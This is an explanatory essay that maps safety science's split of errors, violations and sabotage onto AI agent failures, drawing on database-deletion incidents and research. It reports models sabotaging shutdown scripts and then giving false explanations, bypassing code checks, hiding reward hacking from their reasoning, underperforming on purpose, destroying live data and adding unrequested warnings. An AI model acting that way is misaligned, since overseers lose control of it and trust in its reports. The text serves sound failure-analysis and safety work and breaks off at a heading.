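# How the classification of AI misbehavior determines the choice of countermeasures

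## What kinds of failure does safety science distinguish?

Safety science studies how accidents happen in hazardous work and how to prevent them, and much of it concerns the people doing that work. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), cites an estimate that human acts or omissions play some part in up to 80% of accidents. The field sorts these acts and omissions by what the person intended. An error is a failure the person did not intend. A violation is a knowing departure from a rule or request, without any wish to cause the harm that may follow. Sabotage is an act meant to cause the harm or to defeat the people in charge, and a saboteur usually tries to avoid detection.

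Safety science distinguishes errors, violations and sabotage because they need different remedies. Better design and training reduce errors, changes to rules and incentives reduce violations, and sabotage calls for defenses against an adversary. A manager who mistakes one kind of failure for another is likely to choose the wrong remedy.

AI developers now face the same problem. AI systems carry out long tasks on real computers with little supervision, and some have destroyed data their users needed. Developers then have to decide whether the system made a mistake, took a shortcut or worked against its operators, because the fix depends on the cause.

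### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The best-known version of the classification comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason points out that one can classify errors by intention, action, outcome or context, depending on the purpose of the classification. He began with intention because he was studying the mental processes behind errors. His scheme is a series of questions.

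If a person did not intend to act at all, the movement was involuntary, and Reason does not count it as an error. If the person intended to act but the actions did not go as planned, the failure is a slip or a lapse. A slip is an action that differs from what the person meant to do. HSE describes a chemist who transposed two figures while calculating how much of an alkaline ingredient a reaction needed. The batch ran with 70% of the required amount, which led to a runaway reaction and an explosion that destroyed the plant. A lapse is a failure of memory. In another HSE case, a tanker driver left his nearly full vehicle to answer a telephone, came back and drove away, forgetting that the hose was still connected. About a tonne of flammable liquid escaped.

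A failure is a mistake when the person's actions go as planned but the plan was unsound. An operator who had filled the same tank many times expected the job to take half an hour. Nobody had told him that the inlet pipe was now wider. He ignored the high-level alarms because he thought the tank could not be full so soon, and it overflowed. HSE calls this a rule-based mistake because the operator applied a familiar rule where it no longer held. In a knowledge-based mistake, the person has no suitable rule to apply. For example, a junior doctor might give a kidney patient the standard dose of an antibiotic without knowing that kidney disease requires a different dose.

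Slips and lapses are most common in routine work that an experienced person does almost automatically, and they do not come from lack of skill. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and six people died. Reason reports that the driver told the inquest he had not been thinking of the bus as a double-decker.

### Violations and sabotage

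The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 persuaded Reason that a scheme limited to errors was incomplete, because the operators had deliberately departed from safety procedures shortly before the explosions. In his next chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, he therefore also asks whether the person followed the rule that covered the task and, if not, whether they wanted to damage the system. Reason describes most violations as "deliberate but non-malevolent", meaning that people break the rule on purpose but don't intend the bad outcome that occasionally follows.

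Safety specialists usually divide violations into routine, situational and exceptional ones. A routine violation has become the normal way of working. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, a guide from Australia's offshore energy regulator, gives the example of an office where people use the fire stairs to move between floors even though the rules forbid it. A situational violation comes from the circumstances of the job. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while the wagons were moving toward each other. But some coupling shackles were so short that shunters could connect them only at the moment of contact, when the buffers were compressed. Shunters had to break the rule to couple these wagons, and every year some of them died between the buffers. An exceptional violation is a rare response to something that has already gone wrong. At Chernobyl, the reactor's power had fallen dangerously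 low and the staff should have abandoned their test, but they kept improvising to save it.

Sabotage differs from all of these in its aim. According to NOPSEMA, the planned action in sabotage achieves the desired outcome, which is damage. Reason's everyday example is vandalism on Britain's railways. HSE regards such acts as very rare at work, and in its advice on violations it mostly assumes that people are trying to get the job done.

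Reason also attributes errors and violations to different causes. Errors arise when inattention, forgetting or missing knowledge leaves the mental process behind an action under-specified, and the mind falls back on whatever is familiar. Violations often arise from rules that specify too much. After each accident, an organization tends to forbid the action that led to it. The range of permitted actions therefore shrinks over the years, while the range the job requires may not, and eventually workers cannot do the job without breaking the rules.

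People can break rules without wishing harm, and they can also cause harm deliberately while following the rules. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in 1988, the emergency procedure sent the crew to the galley, where most of those who obeyed died. Some divers who ignored the instruction and climbed down toward the sea survived. British train crews in a labor dispute, by contrast, would "work to rule", following every regulation exactly in order to disrupt the timetable. Reason calls this malicious compliance. A check that looked only at whether people followed the rules would therefore flag the divers, who meant no harm, and miss the train crews' intent to disrupt.

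The categories are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. In the Chernobyl accident alone, Reason finds mistakes by the people who planned the experiment, a slip by an operator who undershot the required power level, and then the violations. Regulators also define the categories differently. HSE treats errors and violations as two separate types of human failure, while NOPSEMA counts a violation as human error whenever it fails to bring about what the violator wanted. In its web guidance, HSE warns that some failures are hard to place in a single category, and that managers often misidentify mistakes caused by poor training as violations.

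### The AI systems in question

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists writing research reports, making online purchases and developing software among the tasks agents perform. Most agents run on language models, which first learn to predict text by training on a very large body of writing.

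Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. Developers don't have to specify how to do the task, but the score only approximates what they want. For example, a coding task may award points when the software's automatic tests pass, and an agent can earn those points either by fixing the fault or by disabling the test. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and training reinforces it like any other behavior that scores well.

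Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. This text, called the chain of thought, sometimes shows what an agent is about to do. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation of an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests. They add that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with those of the developer or user. It is classed as sabotage, like the acts of a hostile insider. Reward hacking can fall into different categories because the term describes how the agent got its score, not what the agent knew. An agent that disables a test commits a violation if it had noted that its user wants the fault repaired, but makes a mistake if it believed the user wanted the test disabled.

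### One deletion, four kinds

Suppose a company tells an agent to fix a failing test and not to touch live data, and an hour later the live database is gone.

The agent made a slip if it meant to clear the small test database but mistyped the path, so that the command ran against the live one. A lapse would be an omitted step, for example if the agent planned to switch its connection to the test copy first and never did. It made a mistake if it typed what it intended but had misread a configuration file and concluded that the live database was the test copy. It committed a violation if it knew which database was live and what the instruction said, and cleared the data anyway because the test would then pass. The violation would be routine if the agent regularly disregarded such limits, and situational if the company had supplied no test database and the test could not pass without the live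 one. If the agent wanted the data gone and used the repair as its opportunity, it committed sabotage.

| Kind | Did the command come out as planned? | Did the agent know it would hit live data? | Did it want the data gone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | No | No | No | Live database deleted |
| Mistake | Yes | No | No | Live database deleted |
| Violation | Yes | Yes | No | Live database deleted |
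| Sabotage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Live database deleted |

The last column is the same in every row, so an investigator cannot tell from the deletion or its size which row applies. Reason complains that managers, journalists and lawyers assume a "false symmetry" between the causes of an error and its effects, and look for a monumental blunder behind every fatal accident. The same absent-minded slip can lead someone to switch on a kettle instead of a toaster or to move the wrong control in a nuclear plant, and how bad the result is depends on the surroundings.

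Real deletions show how much the choice between "slip" and "mistake" depends on detail. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian security news report, retells a developer's account from July 2026. The developer had connected an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to his website's live database and let it run commands on its own. The agent used a tool that compares database layouts. The tool is meant to be given the address of a disposable copy, which it empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. All 22 tables were affected. The losses included users, reviews and nearly 130 catalog entries, and backups restored only part of the data. The agent told the developer that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. According to the report, the agent took the live database for a temporary one,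 which would be a mistake. The same events would also fit a slip, if the agent entered the wrong address by accident, or a different mistake, if it meant to enter the live database's address but didn't know the tool would empty the database.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* similarly leaves open whether the agent overlooked a junction or did not understand what junctions do. Junctions are folders that redirect to another location.

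Three months before the Opus 5 case, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, erased the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. A single command to the firm's cloud provider deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), says the agent "mistakenly" deleted the data after misinterpreting a routine task, but gives the agent's "autonomous decision to delete" as the reason for listing the case. The first phrase describes an error, but the second could equally describe a violation or sabotage. The difference hardly matters for the monitor, because it records harms, in this case a 30-hour outage and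 lost data.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed "systemic failures", not just one mistaken command. Safety research supports his general point. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) distinguishes active failures, which are errors and violations by people on the front line, from latent failures, which are earlier decisions by designers and managers that lie dormant until something triggers them. It cites an analysis of 387 root causes of events at nuclear plants, in which operators initiated only about 8%. In both database cases, somebody had given an agent the power to destroy live data, and an investigation that classifies only the agent's act would miss that earlier decision.

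### What "intended" and "knew" mean for an AI system

Even with people, investigators infer intention rather than observe it. *Error* (2013), a chapter from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a study in which two observers watched the same air traffic controller work in a simulator and noted the errors they saw. Their totals differed substantially, and only a few errors appeared on both lists.

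In what follows, "intended" and "knew" describe patterns in an AI system's behavior. An agent intended a result if its steps converged on that result and it found another way when blocked. It knew a fact if the fact was available to it and shaped what it did. Neither word implies experience or a humanlike mind, and researchers disagree about whether such words suit AI systems at all. Ezell and colleagues sort agents' "cognitive errors" into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, and they likewise say that these analytic categories imply no humanlike mental state. They use "error" more broadly than Reason does, to include an agent's attempt to manipulate a user into buying a product.

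Other AI taxonomies use different criteria. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies what happened between an agent and the people using or encountering it, and warns against treating errors, harms and risks as interchangeable units. That suits a study of how people and agents become misaligned, but it does not separate the four deletions, because the company gave the same instruction and suffered the same loss in each.

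*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), has the AI classification closest to Reason's. It groups risks by the remedies they call for, and separates mistakes, where the AI system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm the developer did not intend, from misalignment, where it knowingly caused harm against the developer's intent. Shah and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this relies on "a very expansive notion" of knowing, which covers even an "instinctive" bias picked up in training. Reason's scheme would place such a bias in a person closer to error. The larger difference is that the paper treats misalignment as one group, where Reason has two. The agent that clears the live database to make a test pass and the agent that wants the data gone both count as misaligned, and the paper names the same driver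 of risk for both, which is that the AI is an adversary.

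## Which remedy follows from each kind, and does the evidence support it?

An agent might clear a database to pass a test or because it aims to destroy the data. Distinguishing these cases is useful only if they need different remedies. For human failures, HSE advises managers to address errors and violations separately because the controls then work better. Researchers have tested parts of this advice, mostly on drivers.

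### Remedies for errors and violations

Slips and lapses do not come from lack of skill, so more training does little to prevent them, and HSE recommends better design of the task or equipment. A good design makes a slip less likely, easier to notice or less harmful. The tanker driver who drove off with his hose connected had filled up at an installation without drive-away protection, which stops a vehicle from leaving while it is attached. The chemical works had no system for checking the chemist's calculation, and the plant could not cope with the runaway reaction. A checklist is a much cheaper measure. If it is partly completed and left in plain view, a worker who returns from an interruption can see which step comes next. HSA's *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from Ireland's workplace regulator, recommends standardizing the design of controls.

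HSE rejects the common alternative of telling people to take more care. On one farm, where managers and staff believed that nobody would have an accident if everyone took care, a driver reversing a manure spreader crushed a worker under its wheel. The tractor had no rear-view mirrors, and the soles of the worker's boots had worn smooth. Mirrors and better boots would have reduced the risk.

People who make mistakes need better information or a better plan. HSE calls training based on good procedures the key to avoiding mistakes. The operator whose tank overflowed needed someone to tell him about the wider pipe. For unfamiliar problems, HSE recommends writing procedures for rare events in advance, so that staff don't have to diagnose a complex problem on the spot. More training would not have been enough before one major tunnel collapse, though, because the organization relied on the experience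 of a single expert who had no reliable instrument for detecting when the tunnel was becoming unstable.

Someone who commits a violation usually knows the rule already, so teaching it again achieves little. For routine violations, HSE recommends monitoring, removing unnecessary rules, explaining the others and involving workers in writing them. It cites a study of Dutch railways in which 95% of the workforce thought they could not finish their work on time if they followed all the rules, and 80% thought the rules were mainly there to assign blame. Stricter enforcement would have delayed the trains or led workers to hide their violations.

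Situational violations call for changes to the job, including better planning and appropriate supervision. In one case, a steel erector whose employer had provided harnesses but nothing to attach them to fell 20 meters to his death. For exceptional violations, HSE recommends training for emergencies. People who break a rule in a crisis often wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the risk, so the violation involves a mistake that training can correct.

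In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason explains why he prefers better rules to harsher penalties. People weigh what they expect to gain from a violation, such as saving time or meeting a deadline, against risks such as injury or dismissal. Because the gains are immediate and the risks seem remote, Reason advises managers to make compliance more attractive by writing procedures that describe the quickest and most efficient way to do the job. In *Error Messages*, a review of a later book by Reason, Darby (2014) adds that most violators don't get caught and that some see no other way to meet their production targets.

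Reason's main evidence is a study of 182 operators on a North Sea oil platform, which compared two explanations of why some broke rules more than others. The first used four factors: whether operators expected to break rules, whether they saw an opportunity to work differently, how skilled and powerful they felt, and how well the work was planned. These factors explained 64% of the variation in rule-breaking. The second, that people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, explained only 20%. Combining the two raised the total to 67%. Reason concludes that a focus on detection and punishment will bring only marginal improvements.

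The percentages make the study's support for that conclusion look stronger than it is. One of the four factors was the operators' own estimate of how likely they were to break rules, which is close to what the researchers were trying to predict. The study also compared workers with one another. If everyone on the platform faced similar supervision, supervision could not explain the differences between them, even if it prevented many violations.

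Punishment is a poor remedy for slips because it works by changing what people choose to do, and slips are unintentional. At most, the threat of a penalty might make people more attentive. A redesign meant to prevent slips may also reduce violations, since HSE lists slow software, frequent false alarms and awkward controls among the features that increase them.

### The culpability decision tree

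In 1997 Reason published the culpability decision tree, a flow chart that helps managers work out which kind of failure occurred after an accident. It is meant for deciding how far to hold an individual responsible, rather than for the broader task of preventing accidents. Airlines, hospitals and transport agencies use versions of it in "just culture" policies, which let staff report honest errors without fear of punishment but still hold them responsible for reckless or malicious acts.

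The tree begins with a deliberate-harm test, in which the manager decides whether the person intended both the action and its consequences. If so, Vietnam Airlines treats the act as possibly criminal and as a matter for outside authorities. Otherwise the manager asks whether alcohol, drugs or illness impaired the person. Someone who took medication for a health problem is less culpable than someone who took drugs recreationally.

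The next test is whether the person knowingly violated a procedure. If so, the procedure itself may still have been at fault. *Decision making chart*, from Finland's transport agency Traficom, asks whether the instructions were available, functional, appropriate and understandable. If they were, the act was possibly reckless; if not, it was a "system induced violation". *A just culture guide*, from Britain's National Health Service, also asks whether the protocol was in routine use, because a nurse who ignores a protocol that the whole ward ignores is not making an unusual choice.

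If the person did not knowingly break a rule, the manager applies the substitution test by asking whether another person with the same motivation, competence and qualifications could have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, disciplining or replacing the individual would leave the next person liable to make the same error. If not, the manager asks whether the employer gave the person inadequate training or selected someone without enough experience. The failure may be negligent only if the employer did neither. Finally, the manager considers the person's history, because someone who makes repeated errors may need extra training or counseling.

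The University of Maryland Medical System's version, UMMS (2020), tells managers to console a person who made an error, coach one who took a risk and consider corrective action against one who was reckless. In all three cases, managers must also look for a failure in the system. Cases of deliberate harm go directly to human resources or, for a physician, to the chief medical officer. The *Just Culture Guide* (2017), used in Los Angeles County, separates risk-taking from recklessness by whether the employee mistakenly believed in good faith that the risk was insignificant or justifiable.

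A British Rail shunter who stood between moving wagons meant no harm but knowingly broke a rule. If his shackle was too short to couple the wagons any other way, the tree would classify his act as a system-induced violation, and the remedy would focus on the shackles. The tanker driver did not knowingly break a rule. Many competent drivers could have forgotten the hose after a telephone call, so he would pass the substitution test, and the remedy would be drive-away protection.

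The tree's result depends on the manager's answers, and the hardest questions concern what another person knew and wanted. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker imagines a prosecutor who is sure of recognizing a willful violation on sight, and asks whether anybody can. The NHS guide reduces the difficulty by having managers assess one action at a time and return to the questions as new information arrives. SwissPSA, which uses an adaptation of the tree, tells managers to decide in the individual's favor when they are uncertain. That rule is sensible for discipline, where the main danger is punishing an innocent person, but less suitable for prevention, because a manager who gives a saboteur the benefit of the doubt may leave their access in place.

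### Evidence that errors and violations differ

The pairings and the decision tree both assume that errors and violations have different causes. Reason, Manstead and colleagues tested this in *Errors and violations on the roads* (1990) by asking 520 drivers how often they committed various errors and violations, then looking for answers that tended to rise and fall together. The answers formed three groups: violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. They would have formed only one if a single tendency toward bad driving lay behind all the behaviors.

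Reported violations declined with age, while reported errors did not. Men of all ages reported more violations than women, and women reported more harmless lapses, although Reason and colleagues note that the women may have been more honest. The researchers concluded that violations need a social and motivational explanation, while errors reflect how people process information.

Their survey, the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, became a standard tool in traffic research, and later studies tested whether its scores predict crashes. *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as a predictor of accidents* (De Winter and Dodou, 2010) identified 174 studies that used the survey, and could relate errors to self-reported crashes in 32 samples and violations in 42. The correlations were 0.10 for errors and 0.13 for violations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *A quarter of a century of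 the DBQ* (De Winter, Dodou and Stanton, 2015) updated the analysis with more than 57,000 participants for each score and found similar results.

| Outcome | Correlation with violations | Correlation with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported crashes | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Self-reported crashes, four surveys of the same drivers combined | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Crashes in police, state or company records | 0.04 | −0.03 |
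| Measured driving speed | 0.24 | −0.08 |

A correlation of 0.13 means that violation scores account for less than 2% of the variation in crashes, and critics think even that correlation is too high. In most of the studies, the same drivers reported both their behavior and their crashes, so the two would correlate simply because some people remember or admit more of everything. *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor* (af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman, 2015) found much larger effects in studies of self-reported crashes than in studies of recorded ones, and estimated that the true correlation between violations and crashes is very close to zero, below 0.07. *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents*, an earlier study by af Wåhlberg and other colleagues, examined four samples of private and professional drivers and found that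 the questionnaire predicted self-reported crashes but not recorded ones.

De Winter and colleagues reply that crashes are too rare for any measure to predict them well. They simulated five million drivers with different underlying risks of crashing. At the crash rate that official records typically show over three years, even a perfect measure of each driver's risk had a correlation of only 0.37 with crashes. Combining four surveys of 975 real drivers gave them more crashes per driver, and the correlations rose to the figures in the table's second row. This answers the objection about small correlations but not the one about self-reports, because the drivers in those surveys also reported their own crashes.

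Measured speed avoids part of that objection because one side of the comparison comes from an instrument or a simulator. Drivers who reported more violations drove faster, while those who reported more errors drove, if anything, slightly slower. This is the best evidence in these studies that the two scores measure different things. But the scores are not independent. Their correlation among the 975 drivers was 0.52, so drivers who reported more errors also tended to report more violations.

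These studies support treating errors and violations as distinct, but none of them tested a remedy on drivers.

### Evidence from enforcement and retraining

Speed cameras are a remedy for violations because they make drivers who speed more likely to be penalized. The 2010 Cochrane systematic review *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?* examined 35 studies that compared roads with cameras to the same roads before installation or to similar roads without cameras. Relative to the comparison roads, the share of vehicles speeding fell by 14% to 65%. All 28 studies that measured crashes found fewer of them. Near the cameras, total crashes fell by 8% to 49%, and fatal and serious crashes fell by 11% to 44%.

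The reviewers judged the studies to be of moderate quality at best, and the studies differed too much to combine into one estimate, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Even so, the results suggest that Reason was too pessimistic about detection and punishment. The difference may be due to the rules involved, since enforcement probably works best when people can comply. A driver who obeys a speed limit loses only a few minutes, but the Dutch railway workers thought they could not finish their work if they obeyed every rule.

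Red-light cameras have a more mixed record. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* (Cohn, Kakar and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 38 studies, only five of which had a low risk of bias. Cameras were associated with 20% fewer injury crashes and 24% fewer right-angle crashes, the kind that happens when a car runs a light into crossing traffic. But they were also associated with 19% more rear-end crashes, perhaps because more drivers braked sharply. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of reviews, cites another analysis that put this increase at 40%. The overview rated none of the 11 enforcement reviews it assessed above moderate quality.

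Cohn and colleagues also cite research showing that cameras are most likely to influence drivers who run red lights intentionally. That fits the theory, since a distracted driver who never notices the light doesn't weigh the fine. Some drivers enter on red because the yellow was too short for them to stop, and a design change should help them more than a camera.

Philadelphia tried both remedies in turn. In *Reducing red light running through longer yellow signal timing*, Retting, Ferguson and Farmer (2008) studied six approaches to two intersections. Engineers first lengthened the yellow phase by about a second, and red-light running fell by 36%. Several months later the city added cameras, and about a year after that the remaining cases had fallen by 96%. Out of every 100 drivers who originally ran the light, the longer yellow stopped 36 and the cameras stopped about 61 more. The researchers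 also observed three intersections in a neighboring state that received neither remedy.

The first result shows that better design prevents some of what police record as violations. The second is harder to reconcile with a strict division between remedies. If cameras removed nearly all the remaining cases, either very few of those drivers had been inattentive or the prospect of a fine made inattentive drivers watch the light more closely. Penalties may therefore prevent some errors when people can choose how closely to attend to a task. The experiment covered only two intersections, so it can't show how common this is.

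Retraining has done much worse. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes*, by Ker, Roberts and colleagues, reviewed courses for people who already had a license and found no evidence that they prevented crashes or injuries. Some outcomes had close to 300,000 participants, enough to rule out even modest benefits with reasonable precision. There may have been a small drop in traffic offenses, but bias could explain it. The lack of a clear effect on crashes is what one would expect if licensed drivers mostly know the rules and crash for other reasons. But the review did not separate errors from violations, so the courses may also have failed because they taught the wrong things.

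### Remedies for sabotage

Better design, training and workable rules are meant for people who want the job to go well. A saboteur does not, and may use good training to do more damage. NOPSEMA recommends that employers investigate sabotage and then discipline those responsible. Discipline comes after the damage, and the threat of it deters only people who expect to get caught and care about the consequences.

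Security agencies concentrate on prevention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on protecting nuclear sites, notes that insiders have access to the site, authority over other people and knowledge of the defenses. Its guidance recommends checking that staff are trustworthy before and during their employment. Since a check can miss someone, it also recommends limiting what any one employee can do. Employees get access only to the areas and information their work requires, and managers divide sensitive tasks so that nobody can complete one alone. Under a two-person rule, two authorized people must be present, and each must know enough to recognize an improper act by the other.

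These limits apply to everyone, so they can work even when nobody has identified the saboteur. They fail if the two people conspire or the second person stops paying attention. They also slow the work, which can lead honest staff to bypass them routinely. But a second person may notice an accidental error as easily as a deliberate one. HSE recommends independent checking for that reason, and the United States' Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) covers careless and accidental harm by insiders in its insider-threat guidance.

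Sabotage is much rarer than speeding, and a successful saboteur may never be discovered, so researchers can't easily compare the number of cases before and after a remedy, as they can with crashes. Support for insider-threat measures comes mainly from past cases and reasoning about what a hostile employee could do.

One such case shows that a defense against one adversary can help another. After hijackers seized four airliners on September 11, 2001, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors that the crew could lock from inside. On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit, and his co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend. The captain tried and failed to break down the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The door had an emergency code for reaching pilots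 who had lost consciousness, but a person inside could override it. The override was meant to keep out hijackers who forced a crew member to reveal the code.

Within days, the European Union's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. The following year it let airlines decide for themselves after assessing the risks. German airlines dropped the rule in 2017, arguing that the extra changeovers meant the cockpit door was open more often and for longer, which weakened protection against hijackers.

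## How can one tell which kind of failure an AI has committed?

Investigators can often rerun an AI agent's task with clearer instructions to see whether the failure happens again, provided someone kept the records, and they can usually read the reasoning the agent wrote before it acted. Researchers have begun to call this work model forensics. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for more of it and describes a hypothetical company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to speed the system up, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should prevent a repeat. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it would get around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

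Investigators can use seven tests, and the kinds of failure predict different results in each.

| Test | Error | Violation | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the chain of thought | A false belief, or a sound plan that the action doesn't match | The rule, then a reason for breaking it | A harmful aim or a plan to avoid detection |
| Question the model afterwards | An account that repeats the misunderstanding | An admission and an excuse | A denial or a false account |
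| State the rule more clearly | Misreadings of the rule disappear | Rarer, but continues where breaking the rule pays | Continues, perhaps less visibly |
| Change what the model gains | Little change | Rises and falls with the benefit of the shortcut | Follows the hidden aim |
| Change whether it believes it is observed | Little change | May fall if getting caught has a cost | Falls under observation |
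| Rerun with edited evidence | A slip rarely recurs; a mistake stops once the facts are plain | Continues when the facts are plain | Continues while the opportunity lasts |
| Inspect internal activity | No sign that the model registered the breach | Signs that it did | Signs of a harmful aim or of concealment |

### Reading the reasoning and questioning the model

Investigators usually start with the chain of thought because it can suggest explanations they would not have thought of. The same post describes a test of the model Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add an automatic check for a common coding fault to a software library and then save a file. The library already contained many such faults, so the check blocked the save. The model could fix them all or bypass the check, which the instructions did not allow. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning often included remarks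 such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which make the bypass look like a violation.

A chain of thought that doesn't mention the rule is much weaker evidence. The review *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes experiments in which Chen and colleagues gave models hints to the answers and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned them. The models disclosed using a hint in well under 20% of cases. Reward hacking also went unmentioned, even in models that nobody had trained to satisfy a monitor. An investigator who assumed that a model didn't know a rule because its reasoning didn't mention it would therefore classify many violations as mistakes.

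If a model's written reasoning shows no intent to misbehave, that is weaker evidence that it had none when the act is simple. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often reveal an intention to cheat when the cheat takes many steps and a lot of exploration, but often don't when it is simple. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, likewise found in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. An elaborate plan to evade monitoring should therefore be easier to find in the reasoning than the motive for a single deletion command.

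Questioning the model afterwards is easy but unreliable. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research told OpenAI models to allow a shutdown of the computer they were running on, and some disabled the shutdown script anyway. When Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish asked the models to explain themselves (*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, 2025), many wrote that they had disabled the script because they needed to finish their task. One wrote that the developer had instructed it to override the shutdown, when its instructions said the opposite. Others wrote that they had put the developer's instructions above the user's. That explanation was probably a rationalization, because the models resisted more often when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the developer's message.

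Aditya and Gerson found a similar gap between stated and actual reasons in *Why did my model do that*. They asked another Kimi model, K2.5, to improve a fundraising email for a company whose main client used its product for mass surveillance. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the investors, and it cited many motives at once to justify this. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35%, a far larger effect than any other single change, although ethics was not the motive the model cited most often.

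Asking an AI what the rule requires can be more useful than asking why it acted as it did. When researchers described the coding task to Kimi K2 Thinking as one that someone else faced, it never answered that the faults should be left unfixed. That makes an honest misreading of the task unlikely, although a model may give the right answer when asked and still fail to apply it while working.

### Stating the rule more clearly

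If an agent misunderstood its instructions, clearer instructions should solve the problem. Researchers spent much of 2025 arguing over whether this explained Palisade's results.

Palisade gave each model a series of simple math problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down. In the initial experiments, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. The newsletter Import AI (2025) listed lower counts for OpenAI's codex-mini (30), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (9) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3). Palisade did not tell the models to allow the shutdown in these runs, so the results could not show that a model would knowingly disobey such an instruction.

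Palisade then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Gemini and Claude complied in every run, but three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the script. Critics pointed out that the instructions still conflicted, because a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the problems. Palisade responded with four clearer prompts, the strongest of which gave allowing shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance became less common but did not end. Codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs despite being told to allow it even if the task was unfinished. That is higher than its original 30%, but Palisade had also changed the set-up in other ways that increased resistance, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

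Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examines Gemini's reasoning in a similar environment. The reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. This idea appeared in 89% of the runs in which Gemini had advance instructions to comply but did not do so at once. After the researchers rewrote the prompt to say that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others, Gemini complied immediately in all 1,000 runs. The same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems.

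A participant in a one-week project at the training organization BlueDot later tested the new wording in Palisade's environment. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports that o4-mini's rate of resistance fell from about 15% to zero, with 100 runs per condition. Palisade measured a rate of 23.4% for the same model and the original prompt, using a larger sample.

| Experiment | What counted as failure | Before clarification | After clarification |
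|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anything except immediate compliance | 93% with no advance instruction; 16% when told to comply | 0% |
| BlueDot, o4-mini | Interfering with the shutdown | About 15% | 0% |
| Palisade, codex-mini | Interfering with the shutdown | 30% with no instruction to allow it | 47%, with other changes to the set-up |

The Google DeepMind figures are not comparable with the others, because a model that merely looked around before complying counted as a failure.

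Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behavior better than a survival drive did. It also tried Palisade's clearer prompts and found them less effective than its own. Palisade replied that Google DeepMind's wording had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested, and that ambiguity did not explain why moving the instruction into the developer's message increased resistance. The two groups disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Palisade had treated a survival drive as only one hypothesis, and mostly not a good one, and both groups thought the models were largely trying to complete their task.

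That leaves open whether the models made a mistake or committed a violation. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that a model might see that avoiding shutdown would help it finish, but not think this justified overriding an explicit order. Clarifying the order would stop such a model as well as a confused one. Gemini's frequent talk of puzzles suggests a mistake. Codex-mini is harder to excuse, because its instruction covered the exact conflict it faced, yet it prevented the shutdown in almost half the runs.

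Researchers have debated why o3 sometimes underperforms on purpose when documents in its environment warn of consequences for scoring too well. In the discussion of *Why did my model do that*, one of the investigators noted that a smooth decline in this behavior as the instructions become more explicit could mean either that the model was confused about what the user wanted or that it was trying to make sure its developer would deploy it.

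### Changing the gain and the observer

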